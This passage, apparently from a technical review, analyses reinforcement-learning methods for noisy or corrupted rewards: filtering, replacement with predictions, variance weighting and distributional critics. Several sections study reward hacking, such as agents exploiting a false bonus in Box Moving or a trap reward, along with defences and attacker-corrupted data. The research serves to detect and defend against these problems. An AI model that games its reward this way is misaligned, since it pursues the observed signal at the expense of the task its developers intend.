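The program cannot distinguish the two cases from the rewards alone, but it sometimes can if the estimator receives extra inputs. If the next state s′ shows the broken tray, an estimator that receives s′ can learn to predict −20 after a drop, and the penalty no longer looks abnormal. A sensor fault usually leaves no such trace in the next state. For this to work, the program must keep flagged rewards in the estimator's training data until the network has trained on enough drops.

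### Direct tests of discarding

There are very few direct tests of this kind of filter. The abstract of *Enhancing performance of reinforcement learning models in the presence of noisy rewards* (Kumar, 2019) describes pairing the agent with a noise filter, a non-linear approximator that estimates the true reward, and reports better performance with noisy rewards. Estimating the true reward suggests that the filter replaces noisy rewards rather than discarding them, but the abstract does not specify.

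*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which an agent raises its observed reward while doing worse at the intended task. One of its test environments, Box Moving, is a small grid where the agent steps on arrows to push a box and is meant to push it upwards. A cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5, and an agent that keeps collecting it pushes the box down. Before training there, the agent and a reward estimator are both trained in a safe version without the bonus.

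In one variant, the program discarded every step whose observed reward differed too much from the prediction. The agent fell short of the best policy, which Opryshko and colleagues attribute to the filter also removing legitimate, informative steps. They list a threshold of 0.05 for their grid experiments, one hundredth of the false bonus, so a small prediction error is enough to flag a correct reward. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a strict filter than against discarding in general.

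Opryshko and colleagues then used the same threshold only to decide which steps deserved a closer look. For each flagged step, the program:

1. makes two copies of the agent and trains each for 5,000 updates, adding the suspicious step to every batch for one copy only;
2. runs both resulting policies from the same starting states, for 20 trials of 30 steps each;
3. scores them with the current estimator and value function, which it holds fixed during the test;
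4. accepts the step if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other, and discards it otherwise.

The program tests whether learning from a surprising reward would lead to behaviour that the estimator already rates as worse. In Box Moving, an agent that learns from the false bonus starts pushing the box down, which the estimator rates poorly, so the program discards the step. Opryshko and colleagues also built a version in which a bonus of 5 does not interfere with pushing the box up. The program accepted those steps, and the agent learned the best policy. A threshold alone would treat the two bonuses alike, since both are equally far from the predictions of an estimator trained without them.

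Over ten runs on each of seven tasks, four in grids and three in MuJoCo, this method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true rewards. If the score of each policy is within ε of its true return, a comparison of two scores can be off by at most 2ε, so the program never discards a step that would have improved the true return by more than 2ε. This limit can be loose, however. With the grid settings of 30 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, an estimator that is off by 0.05 at every step can shift a score by 0.79, before counting any error in the value function. Opryshko and colleagues expect much of this error to cancel because the same estimator scores both copies.

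The extra test made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the MuJoCo tasks. In every task except Box Moving, it also needed the environment's true rules to simulate the trials, and real robots do not have these. The estimator also needed some initial data free of hacking. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for all ten runs, but without any such steps, the agent exploited the bonus just as an unprotected agent did.

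Three of their findings apply to any filter that discards steps:

- Replacing a rejected reward with a large penalty worked less well than discarding the step. The penalties taught both copies to avoid the hack, so the comparison could no longer reveal what the step would have led to.
- After the program discarded one hacking step, it sometimes missed another in the same episode, because the replay buffer no longer contained a path to it from the start. Ending the episode after each rejection solved this.
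- In another grid task, changing the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten made detection less reliable. The change was purely visual, but it threw off the estimator's predictions.

A hack whose reward the estimator has already learned to predict would pass both the threshold and the closer test. In the boat race, an example from Opryshko and colleagues, an estimator trained on the game's score would correctly predict the points for circling.

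They also tried a much simpler defence without a filter. They stopped training the estimator after the initial practice and replaced every reward with its prediction. An agent trained this way matched the agent trained on true rewards in five of the seven tasks. It failed in a task where the estimator had learned the reward badly, but the filtered agent did not fail there. Discarding abnormal rewards therefore had a clear advantage only where the estimator's predictions were too poor to replace the rewards.

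### Discarding human feedback

Li (2024), in *CANOR COACH*, tested discarding in a setting where a teacher watches the agent and marks actions as good (+1) or bad (−1), and the agent learns only from these marks. Li trained a classifier on a small set of correct examples to predict the teacher's mark from the state and action. For each batch, the program computes the classifier's loss on every mark and discards the marks with the highest losses. If 30 percent of the marks are wrong, it discards 30 percent of the batch. The teacher in these experiments was a program, and Li randomly flipped some of its marks.

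Li reports the share of the remaining feedback that was correct. Because the number of discarded marks equals the number of wrong ones, that share also determines the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. These are the approximate results for Cart Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with 30 percent of the marks wrong:

| Classifier | Kept marks that are correct | Wrong marks discarded | Correct marks discarded |
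|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 25 examples, then fixed | 70 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Fixed, with more examples | 80 percent | 53 percent | 20 percent |
| Fixed, best result | 85 percent | 65 percent | 15 percent |
| Started on 25 examples, updated during training | 95 percent | 88 percent | 5 percent |

The classifier in the top row is no better than discarding at random. A few more examples made a large difference, and the agent needed at least 30 to learn the task with a fixed classifier. Even then, the classifier became less accurate as the agent improved and reached states unlike the examples. Updating the classifier on the marks it had accepted reversed this decline at 30 percent noise. At 40 percent, its accuracy fell and then fluctuated because it accepted more wrong marks and trained on them.

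Harder tasks gave worse results. In Door Key, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, the agent with a fixed classifier improved at first and then got steadily worse. In Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, the agent with a fixed classifier did worse than one without a filter. Updating the classifier helped in Door Key at 30 percent noise but failed completely in Lunar Lander.

Li then reversed some of the most suspicious marks instead of discarding them. With this change, the agent landed successfully on average at 20 and 30 percent noise, but not at 40 percent. Reversing a mark is a form of replacement, so these successes are not evidence for discarding alone. They are consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which reversing helps when errors are common.

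The method also depends on knowing the error rate. Li's procedure estimates this rate by looking for contradictory marks in similar states. With 500 marks and a true error rate of 40 percent, the average estimate was 28 percent. A filter with that setting would leave at least 12 wrong marks in every 100. With 5,000 marks the estimate rose to 38 percent, but that is more feedback than the agent received in some of the experiments. Errors in the classifier's initial examples also hurt performance. In Cart Pole, the full method with reversal withstood error rates of 10 and 20 percent in these examples, but at 30 percent it did no better than learning without a filter.

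Li also tried discarding every mark that disagreed with the classifier's prediction, which amounts to a fixed threshold, but this worked less well than ranking the marks by loss. A classifier trained on so few examples often mispredicts marks, but its loss still tends to be higher for wrong marks than for correct ones.

When feedback was unlimited, the agent eventually learned Cart Pole without a filter even at 40 percent noise. This is expected, because random flips at that rate still leave the better action with the higher average feedback. Filtering mainly made learning faster, and it helped more when the teacher could give only a limited amount of feedback. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) describes a closely related classifier that filters a teacher's feedback when it is noisy and scarce.

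### Screening preference labels

Some agents get their rewards from a reward model trained on comparisons. A person picks the better of two short clips of behaviour, and the model learns to give that clip the higher total reward. Wrong choices corrupt the model's training data, so the natural place to filter them is before the model trains on them. The filter discards suspicious choices, and the agent still learns from every reward the model produces.

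*RIME* (2024) measures how far each label departs from the reward model's prediction. When a person picks one clip over the other, the measure is −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the chosen clip. It is about 0.1 when q is 90 percent and about 3.0 when q is 5 percent.

A threshold can be calculated from the model's loss on correct labels. If no correct label has a loss above 0.1, the model always gives the better clip a probability of at least 90.5 percent and the other clip at most 9.5 percent. A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least −ln 0.095, or about 2.35, so any threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 separates correct labels from wrong ones perfectly. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses the formula −ln ρ + αρ, where ρ is the largest loss among the labels accepted in the latest update and α is a setting of at most 0.5. With ρ at 0.1 and α at 0.5, this formula also gives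 about 2.35.

The gap between the losses of correct and incorrect labels narrows as the reward model's fit gets worse. Once correct labels can have losses of 0.69, which means the model may give the better clip only a 50 percent chance of being preferred, no threshold is guaranteed to separate them from incorrect ones. This happens early in training and whenever the agent reaches unfamiliar states. *RIME* therefore adjusts the threshold as the states change and pretrains the reward model to give it a better start.

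*RIME* and *Preference VLM* both sort labels into three groups instead of two. *RIME* keeps labels with a low loss, reverses those with a loss above a second, higher threshold, and discards the rest. *Preference VLM* gets its labels from a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, and sends the uncertain ones to a person. This takes more work than discarding them, but a person can recognise a rare success that the reward model has not yet learned to predict.

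### Removing outliers without a reward estimator

A program can also look for abnormal data without predicting rewards, most simply by comparing repeated readings. Maity and Mitra collect all the past rewards for each state and action and take a trimmed mean, which leaves out the extremes. This method suits small problems in which the agent returns to the same state many times.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, developed a method for larger problems called filtered policy gradient. It works with the advantage of each action, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected, which combines the later rewards in the episode. In each round, the program:

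1. finds the change to the policy that best fits all the advantages in the batch;
2. measures how far each step disagrees with that fit;
3. finds the direction in which the disagreements are largest overall;
4. removes the steps that disagree most along that direction.

After four rounds, the method updates both the policy and the value function on the remaining steps. An attacker must push the policy consistently in one direction to change what it learns, so looking for a common direction makes sense. The method also avoids gaps in multi-step returns because it evaluates advantages instead of single rewards.

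Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the filter on six MuJoCo tasks against an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the episodes. In those episodes, the attacker reversed the sign of every reward and multiplied it by up to 64. A standard algorithm failed under this attack, while the filtered version did as well as the standard one did without an attack. This held on all six tasks, though each had only three runs.

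In a further demonstration with a multiplier of 100, the two-legged HalfCheetah learned to run backwards under the standard algorithm. Averaging the rewards suggests why. If 1 percent of rewards are multiplied by −100, a true reward of r becomes 0.99r − 1.00r on average, or −0.01r, so the better action looks slightly worse. With a multiplier of 64, the average is still 0.35r, which preserves the ranking of actions, so the failure there probably came from the enormous noise.

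By default, the program removes twice the assumed amount of corrupted data. With 1 percent corruption and 25,000 steps per batch, it discards 500 steps to catch about 250 corrupted ones, so at least half of the discarded steps are uncorrupted. This loss is tolerable with large batches. To set the amount it removes, the program needs an upper limit on the share of data the attacker can corrupt, although the version that Zhang, Chen and colleagues analyse mathematically does not.

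The filter caught a larger share of the corrupted data as the attacker's multiplier grew. The errors it missed did little damage in these experiments, since the standard algorithm learned well without any filter at multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 on Humanoid, the hardest task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable against an attacker this powerful. No algorithm can guarantee a return closer to the best than ε/(2(1 − γ)), where ε is the attacker's share of the episodes, because the attacker can make one environment look like another. Their own guarantee, which assumes a linear value function, is much weaker. Its bound on the loss scales with the fourth root of ε, so halving the bound requires a sixteenfold cut in corruption.

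## Replacing every observed reward with the prediction

A training program can give the agent the estimator's prediction at every step, whether or not the observed reward looks abnormal, so it needs no threshold. Romoff and colleagues proposed this in 2018, particularly for robots. A faulty reward reading then affects the agent only by shifting the estimator's predictions.

### Two losses

The method adds one network to an actor-critic agent. The estimator R̂ learns from the observed reward r̃ by squared error:

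(r̃ − R̂(s))²

The value function V learns from the prediction:

(R̂(s) + γV(s′) − V(s))²

In the second loss, R̂(s) replaces r̃, and the rest of the value update stays the same. Romoff and colleagues point out that the estimator is a value function with a discount factor of zero, because it predicts the return over a single step. They therefore gave it the same structure as the value network but kept the two networks separate. In the formulas, the estimator receives only the state, but for the robot tasks it also received the action and the next state.

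Suppose the estimator predicts 1 and a fault produces a reading of −20. If one training step moves the estimate by 1 percent of the error, the prediction falls to 0.79, and the agent learns from 0.79 instead of −20. The fault still slightly lowers the predictions for similar situations until later readings raise them.

### How averaging reduces the variance

Romoff and colleagues prove the benefit for the tabular case, in which a program keeps a separate entry for each state instead of using a network. The estimator is then the average of the N rewards observed in that state. An ordinary agent learns from the target G = r̃ + γV(s′), which has this variance:

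Var[G] = Var[r̃] + Var[γV(s′)] + 2Cov[r̃, γV(s′)]

The last term is the covariance, which measures whether high rewards tend to come with high or low values of the next state. Assume for now that it is zero. The sum of N independent rewards has N times the variance of one reward. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the average has a variance of Var[r̃]/N. The target with the average in place of the observed reward, Ĝ = R̂(s) + γV(s′), therefore has this variance:

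Var[Ĝ] = Var[r̃]/N + Var[γV(s′)]

For example, a state might give a reward of 5 half the time and 0 otherwise. A single reward then has a variance of 6.25, while the average over 25 visits has a variance of 0.25. If γV(s′) has a variance of 4, replacing the observed reward with this average lowers the target's variance from 10.25 to 4.25. More visits cannot bring it below 4, because averaging rewards does not reduce the variance of γV(s′).

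An ordinary agent also averages its rewards to some extent, because each update moves V(s) only a fraction η of the way to the target. If the next state's value is fixed, the variance of V(s) settles at η/(2 − η) times the variance of the reward. In the example, the standard deviation of V(s) is 0.57 when η is 0.1 and 1.44 when η is 0.5. A small η removes much of the noise but makes V(s) slow to follow changes in the next state's value. An agent that averages the reward separately can use a large η without passing all the reward noise on to V(s).

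Romoff and colleagues tested this on a chain of five states. The agent always moves right, and the episode ends at the last state. Each state has a reward of 1, 2 or 5, which the agent receives half the time. Otherwise it receives 0. They measured the error in the estimated values over 100 episodes at a range of learning rates. Averaging the rewards gave more accurate values, even at high learning rates, and a ten-state chain gave similar results. The experiment tests only variance reduction, because the random rewards are true rewards and the agent makes no choices.

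### When replacement adds variance

The covariance is not always zero. If V is fixed and the average includes the current reward, averaging divides the covariance by N as well. The change in variance is then:

Var[Ĝ] − Var[G] = −(1 − 1/N) × (Var[r̃] + 2Cov[r̃, γV(s′)])

Replacement therefore reduces the variance only if:

Var[r̃] > −2Cov[r̃, γV(s′)]

Romoff and colleagues derive the same condition for large N. It holds whenever the reward varies and the covariance is zero or positive. It can fail when a high reward now means a lower return later.

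For example, a delivery robot's customers might pay 10 either at pickup or at delivery, with equal probability. If the customer pays at pickup, the reward is 10 and γV(s′) is 0. Otherwise the reward is 0 and γV(s′) is 10. With the observed rewards, the target is always 10. Replacing each reward with the average, 5, makes the target either 5 or 15, which adds noise to a target that had none. The condition fails here because the reward's variance is 25 and would have to exceed 50, twice the size of the covariance of −25.

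An estimator that also receives the next state can avoid this if that state records whether the customer has paid. It then predicts 10 or 0 as appropriate, and the target is 10 again.

A neural network doesn't compute exact averages, so Romoff and colleagues also measured the variance on the MuJoCo robot tasks. In ten trials, they used a trained policy and estimator to train a new value function for 100 more episodes. The predictions reduced the variance by an average of 59.7 percent under Gaussian noise, 76.7 percent under random replacement and 62.5 percent under dropout to zero.

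Lower variance does not guarantee better rewards, though. A network that always predicted the same number would reduce the reward's variance to zero but teach the agent nothing about which actions are better. On Reacher without any noise, the predictions cut the variance from 4.95 to 0.02, so the estimator must have smoothed away real differences between rewards.

### Tests on robots and Atari games

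For the main robot experiments, Romoff and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm, on Reacher, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each agent trained for a million steps. Scores are the average return over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds.

They compared replacement with two baselines. One was plain PPO, and the other, PPO+, predicted rewards only as an auxiliary task, an extra exercise meant to improve the network's internal features. The general form of its loss for the value network is:

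(r̃ + γV(s′) − V(s))² + λ(r̃ − R̂(s))²

Here λ sets the weight of the extra task. The value function and the reward prediction share their hidden layers, so learning to predict rewards also changes the features that the value function uses. But the agent still learns from r̃. In the state where the reward is 5 or 0, the reward adds a variance of 6.25 to the target, however well the network predicts it.

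Without noise, PPO+ had the best score on all four tasks, and replacement scored an average of 7.63 percent below it. Compared with plain PPO, replacement scored about 1.7 percent lower on average.

Noise reversed the order. Replacing rewards with predictions beat both baselines in all 32 combinations of task and noise level with Gaussian noise or random replacement, while PPO+ beat plain PPO in only 13. The method's advantage may depend on the set-up, since Chen and colleagues later found that it scored about the same on average as plain PPO on these four tasks.

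The Atari experiments used advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older relative of PPO, with the same two kinds of baseline. Romoff and colleagues clipped each reward to between −1 and 1 before adding noise. Each score is an average over all episodes in 10 million training steps, so an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level late. Each score comes from only three runs. The researchers tried five learning rates for the estimator on Pong and used the best one for every game.

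The table gives results for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the highest level in both sets of experiments. "Best baseline" means the better of the plain algorithm and the version with the auxiliary task.

| Task | Random play | Best baseline, no noise | Best baseline, with noise | Replacement, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −272 | 1,463 | −131 | 563 |
| Hopper | 17 | 1,992 | 1,188 | 1,580 |
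| Reacher | −43.1 | −6.4 | −29.1 | −25.7 |
| Walker2d | 1.5 | 2,672 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Beam Rider | 337 | 2,152 | 393 | 672 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 275 | 10.9 | 210 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 10.0 | −20.4 | −20.3 |
| Qbert | 164 | 7,332 | 531 | 2,905 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 1,381 | 185 | 321 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 630 | 218 | 474 |

The benefit varies widely by task. In Breakout and Space Invaders, replacement preserved about three quarters of the noise-free score, while the baselines lost most of theirs. In Pong, all the agents played about as badly as a random agent. On Reacher, the improvement was small, and every agent did far worse than it would have without noise.

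### Weak results under dropout

The results differed when Romoff and colleagues set between 60 and 95 percent of the rewards in the robot tasks to zero. Replacing observed rewards with predictions beat both baselines in only 11 of the 20 combinations of task and dropout rate. It improved performance on Walker2d at every rate but reduced it on HalfCheetah and Reacher at every rate up to 90 percent. The average gain was about zero at 60 percent dropout, −5.3 percent at 70 percent and 3.8 percent at 80 percent, and became large only at 90 and 95 percent. The published gain of 14.5 percent for HalfCheetah at 70 percent dropout has the wrong sign, since replacement scored 1,077 and the better baseline scored 1,306.

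One reason is that dropout did little harm. With nine in ten rewards erased, plain PPO still scored 1,239 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,392 when it received them all. Dropout can't produce an error larger than the reward, and the rewards in these experiments seem to have been small. At 60 percent dropout on Hopper, the average squared error of the observed rewards was 0.011. Dividing by 0.6, the share of rewards erased, gives an average squared reward of 0.018, or a typical reward of about 0.14. The program had presumably scaled the rewards down before training. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 is nearly three times as large as such a reward.

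The estimator also learned poorly from data that was mostly zeros. If the true reward is r and a share p of the readings drop to zero, the average squared error of the observed rewards is pr². An estimator that learned the exact average of the readings would predict (1 − p)r, with a squared error of p²r². At 60 percent dropout, replacing the observed rewards with predictions should therefore reduce the error from 0.6r² to 0.36r². On Hopper, the error rose from 0.011 to 0.017. In all 20 dropout cases, the predictions were no closer to the true rewards than the observed rewards were.

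Romoff and colleagues suggest that the imbalance between zeros and other rewards caused the problem, perhaps together with a known weakness of Adam, the optimisation method that adjusted the network's weights. The problem was less visible on Atari, where the average gain was 10 percent at 30 percent dropout, 21 percent at 50 percent and 43 percent at 75 percent, although performance on Seaquest fell at the first two levels.

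### How the gain is computed

Romoff and colleagues summarise their results as a percentage gain over the better baseline:

gain = (replacement − best baseline) / |best baseline − random play|

The denominator is the difference between the baseline's score and a random agent's score. Subtracting the random agent's score makes sense, because a Pong agent that scores −20 has learned almost nothing. But noise brings the baseline's score closer to the random agent's, which shrinks the denominator and inflates the gain.

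Breakout at noise 0.4 shows the effect. Replacement scored 209.68, the better baseline 10.93 and random play 1.7:

(209.68 − 10.93) / (10.93 − 1.7) = 198.75 / 9.23 ≈ 21.53

Replacing every observed reward with the prediction scored 209.68, compared with 9.23 for the baseline. The published gain is 2,153 percent. The improvement is real, since the baseline had almost stopped learning, but the percentage depends mostly on the baseline's low score. If the baseline had scored 5 points lower, the gain would have been about 4,800 percent with the same replacement score.

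In Pong at noise 0.3, the published gain is 1,883 percent. Replacement scored −15.1 and the baseline −20.4, in a game where scores run from −21 to 21. With three runs, one better run could explain the difference, since two runs at −20.4 and one at −4.4 would give the same average.

The formula gives even stranger results when the baseline scores below random play. On HalfCheetah with 40 percent of rewards replaced by random numbers, the baseline scored −305, random play −272 and replacement 368. The gain is 673/33, or about 2,044 percent. If the baseline had scored −372, the gain would have been only 740 percent, because the absolute value makes the denominator grow as the baseline drops further below random play. This task also raises the average gain at that noise level to 557 percent, compared with 62 percent for the other three tasks.

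The gain can be positive even when the agent does worse than random movement. On Reacher with 95 percent dropout, replacement scored −44.3, compared with −43.1 for random movement and −50.4 for the baseline. The formula gives a gain of 83 percent.

A fixed denominator avoids these problems. For each task, one can divide the improvement by the distance between random play and the best baseline *without* noise. A gain of 100 percent then means the whole distance from acting at random to the best score that either baseline reached on clean rewards. The table applies this to the four robot tasks:

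| Noise in the reward | Published average gain | Average gain with a fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8% | −8% |
| Gaussian, 0.1 | 29% | 18% |
| Gaussian, 0.2 | 74% | 24% |
| Gaussian, 0.3 | 90% | 22% |
| Gaussian, 0.4 | 176% | 23% |
| Random replacement, 10% | 84% | 31% |
| Random replacement, 20% | 98% | 26% |
| Random replacement, 30% | 184% | 20% |
| Random replacement, 40% | 557% | 23% |
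| Dropout, 60% | 0% | −1% |
| Dropout, 70% | −5% | −6% |
| Dropout, 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Dropout, 90% | 59% | 15% |
| Dropout, 95% | 105% | 29% |

With random replacement, the published gain rises from 84 to 557 percent as the noise increases, while the gain on the fixed scale falls from 31 to 23 percent. The method's advantage under Gaussian noise is also roughly constant from 0.2 upwards. A steady improvement of about a fifth to a third of the full range is still substantial, but it is not evidence that the method becomes more effective as rewards get noisier. The gain clearly grows on both scales only with dropout.

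### Why biased errors remain

Replacement removes noise around the average observed reward, but the average itself may be wrong. With squared error, the estimator learns to predict that average, so the agent's target has the same expected value as before. If N independent readings of one situation go into the average, its expected squared error is:

(average observed reward − true reward)² + Var[r̃]/N

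More data shrinks only the second term. For the left action in the left-or-right example, the true reward is 1 but the observed rewards average −1.1, so the first term is 2.1², or 4.41. A single observed reward has an expected squared error of 44.1. Averaging 100 rewards reduces this to 4.81, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 4.41. Replacing each observed reward with such an average removes about 90 percent of the squared error, but the agent still prefers the wrong action.

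The method could still work under random replacement and dropout, because these errors only shrink the average reward by a constant factor.

Wang and colleagues tried replacing rewards with sample averages under noise that can change which policy is best. They used Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step until the pole falls, up to 200 steps. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. Agents that relied on averaging alone generally failed to reach the best policy.

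At a flip rate of 70 percent, one of the levels in the Cart Pole experiments, the average reward per step is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Balancing the pole for 200 steps then brings a total of −80, while dropping it after 10 steps brings only −4. An agent with perfect averages would therefore learn to drop the pole as quickly as possible. Below a flip rate of 50 percent, the average stays positive, so keeping the pole up remains the best policy and averaging can help the agent find it sooner. Wang and colleagues found that averaging also improved learning in several cases when combined with a separate correction for the bias.

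## Predicting the spread of rewards as well as the average

An estimator that predicts only the average reward does not show how far observed rewards usually fall from it. A robot's reward sensor might be accurate to about 0.1 in a bright room but only to about 1 in a dark corridor. A reading that differs from the prediction by 0.8 is almost certainly faulty in the room but normal in the corridor, and a filter with one fixed threshold treats both alike. A network can learn how much the rewards vary in each place if it predicts their variance as well as their average.

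### A loss that includes the variance

The network outputs two numbers for each situation, a mean μ and a variance v. The training program assumes that observed rewards follow a bell curve with that mean and variance, and it penalises the network for giving the observed reward a low probability. Apart from a constant, the penalty is:

loss = (r̃ − μ)² / 2v + ½ ln v

The first term is the squared error divided by the variance v, so a large v reduces the penalty for a poor prediction. The second term prevents the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. If the average squared error in some situation is 4, the average loss is 2.00 at v = 1, 1.19 at v = 4 and 1.51 at v = 16. The loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error.

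Each reading pulls μ towards itself with a strength of (r̃ − μ)/v. With a variance of 0.01 in the room and 1 in the corridor, a corridor reading pulls a hundredth as hard as a room reading with the same error. This helps when the network has to make similar predictions for both places. Suppose the true reward is 1 in both, ten room readings average 1.0, and ten corridor readings average 0.4. A network that must give all twenty the same prediction outputs 0.7 under squared error. If the loss accounts for the variances, it outputs (100 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.4)/101, or about 0.99.

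The weighting has no effect within a single situation, because every reading there has the same predicted variance. For the sensor that reads −20 one time in ten, the network still predicts a mean of −1.1, now with a variance of 39.7. Predicting the variance therefore reduces the influence of noisy situations but does not correct a biased average.

The loss can also make the network ignore a rare success. Suppose the network predicts a mean of 0 and a variance v of 1 when the agent earns a correct reward of 10 for the first time. Raising v to 100 cuts the loss from 50 to 2.8 without changing the mean. It also shrinks the gradient of the loss with respect to the mean from 10 to 0.1 in size, so the new reward barely changes the predicted mean. An upper limit on v reduces this risk.

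A program can use the predicted variance, v, in two ways. A filter can divide each residual by √v before comparing it with the threshold, so that it tolerates larger residuals where rewards are predicted to vary more. A reweighting method can keep every reward and shrink the agent's update where v is large.

### Variance prediction on Atari games

Suzuki and Ogata tested reweighting in *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards*. They started with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm in which copies of the agent, 32 in this case, play in parallel and share what they learn. They gave the critic a branch that outputs a variance and replaced its squared error with the Gaussian loss. The value function V(s) takes the place of μ, so there is no separate reward estimator. Observed rewards stay in the critic's target but change the critic less where the predicted variance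 is high. The actor receives features from the critic, so a steadier critic should make the policy steadier too.

The predicted variance may include more than errors in the reward. The paper's formula compares V(s) with the reward at a single step, but A3C normally trains the critic on a multi-step target, which here covers five steps. If the loss uses that target, the variance also reflects chance events in the game and variation in the agent's choices.

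Suzuki and Ogata trained agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Pong with Gaussian noise of variance 0, 0.03 or 0.05, five times in each condition. The modified agent learned faster than the original in all three games at every noise level, but its highest scores were about the same. The difference was largest at 0.03, where the original agent's final score depended heavily on its random starting weights. At 0.05, the modified agent also deteriorated. That variance is equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.22, about half the highest level in Romoff and colleagues' Atari tests. Suzuki and Ogata reported their results only as learning curves, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with other methods.

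The modified agent was faster even without added noise. Suzuki and Ogata suggest that ordinary game rewards already contain some uncertainty. The extra branch could also have helped on its own, because it gives the actor more features, and they did not test the branch without the new loss. The added noise was equally strong in every state, so all rewards were equally reliable, and dividing every error by the same number only changes the size of the updates. Noise that varies from place to place, like that of the sensor in the corridor, would be a better test of this method.

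### Discounting rewards when estimates disagree

Another measure of spread is the disagreement among several estimates of the same quantity. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five value estimators and obtains three reward ratings for each action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest score:

J(s, a) = Q(s, a) / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

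Q(s, a) is the average of the five value estimates, σₘ is their standard deviation, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the three ratings. With the published settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + σₘ + σₕ. An action with an average value of 6 scores 6 if both standard deviations are 0, and 2 if they add up to 2. A proof in the same paper discounts only the reward rather than the whole value, but both versions are forms of reweighting.

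The formula handles negative values badly because division moves them towards zero. An action worth −10 with a combined standard deviation of 4 scores −2, so the agent would choose it over an action that is certain to be worth −3.

Singha tested the method mainly on small grids where reaching the goal earns 10 and each step costs 0.1. A trap gives an observed reward of 4, but its true reward includes a penalty. On a 6 × 6 grid, ordinary Q-learning visited the trap about 16 times per episode late in training, while the discounting agent almost never did. The agent made 4 visits when it used only the disagreement among value estimators, and 9 when it used only the disagreement among ratings. When it calculated both kinds of disagreement but didn't use them in the score, it made 13.5 visits.

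In a separate test, Singha added Gaussian noise of 10, 20 and 30 percent to the ratings. The agents without discounting averaged 6.2 safety violations with no added noise and 23.4 at 30 percent. The discounting agent stayed between 0.3 and 0.4.

The raters in these experiments were programs, and Singha made one of them noisier at the traps, with a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of the 0.2 used elsewhere. The raters therefore disagreed more at the traps by design. If human raters all fell for the same trick, they would agree with one another, and σₕ would be close to zero where the reward is wrong.

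A low number of violations can also mean that the agent does very little. On the 6 × 6 grid, the discounting agent's true return was −4.0, which is what 40 steps at −0.1 would give if it never reached the goal. But its observed return was 9.1, about what it would earn by walking straight to the goal. These figures are 13.1 apart, but the paper reports a gap of 3.2. These inconsistencies make the results weak evidence that the agent learned to do the intended task and not only to avoid the trap.

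### Moving a reward into the most probable bin

A mean and a variance cannot describe every pattern of errors. For example, a mean of −1.1 and a variance of 39.7 fit both a wide bell curve and a set of nine readings of 1 and one of −20. The classifier of Chen and colleagues, which they call a distributional reward critic, avoids this limitation by giving each bin of rewards its own probability. It receives the state, action and next state, and learns through ordinal cross-entropy.

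The program then takes the most probable bin and moves the observed reward into it:

r̂ = r̃ + ℓ × (most probable bin − observed bin)

Here ℓ is the length of a bin. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 6 and the program uses six bins of length 1, numbered from 0 to 5. The true reward is 2.3, but a fault turns it into 5.3, which falls in bin 5. Based on the rest of its experience, the network gives bin 2 the highest probability for this situation. The corrected reward is 5.3 + 1 × (2 − 5) = 2.3, which is the true reward.

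This method replaces the observed reward, but the corrected reward keeps the observed reward's position within its bin. In a HalfCheetah run with six bins, one bin contained most of the early rewards. If the agent had received that bin's midpoint each time, most steps would have looked equally good.

The program leaves an observed reward unchanged if it is already in the most probable bin, so the edges of the bin act somewhat like a threshold. These edges can also make errors larger. For example, if the true reward is 2.9 and noise raises it to 3.1, the program moves it down a bin to 2.1, which increases the error from 0.2 to 0.8.

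The correction assumes that the most probable bin contains the true reward, which fails when the true reward is itself random. In the earlier gamble, an action gave a reward of 20 in 5 percent of cases and 0 otherwise. Unless the next state shows which outcome occurred, the most probable bin contains 0, and the program changes each correct 20 to roughly 0. The agent then undervalues the gamble, just as it does when a filter discards the 20s.

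### Choosing the number of bins and the range

The number of bins affects whether the correction is exact, because the error must be a whole multiple of the bin length. In the example, the fault moved the reward by 3, or three bins of length 1. With three bins of length 2, the observed 5.3 falls in the top bin and the true 2.3 in the middle one, so the program subtracts 2 and gets 3.3. With twelve bins of length 0.5, it subtracts six bin lengths and gets 2.3 again. Using more bins also requires more data, because each bin contains fewer examples.

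Chen and colleagues therefore developed a general version that trains several critics with different numbers of bins and compares their losses. Suppose the range is 0 to 3, and a true reward of 0.3 arrives as 0.3 in 80 percent of cases, 1.3 in 10 percent and 2.3 in 10 percent. These are the lowest average cross-entropies that a network could reach:

| Number of bins | Lowest cross-entropy |
|---|---|
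| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.64 |

With two bins, 0.3 and 1.3 fall in the same bin, so there is less to predict and the loss is lower. With six bins, three stay empty and the loss is the same as with three bins. The loss therefore stops rising at the right number of bins.

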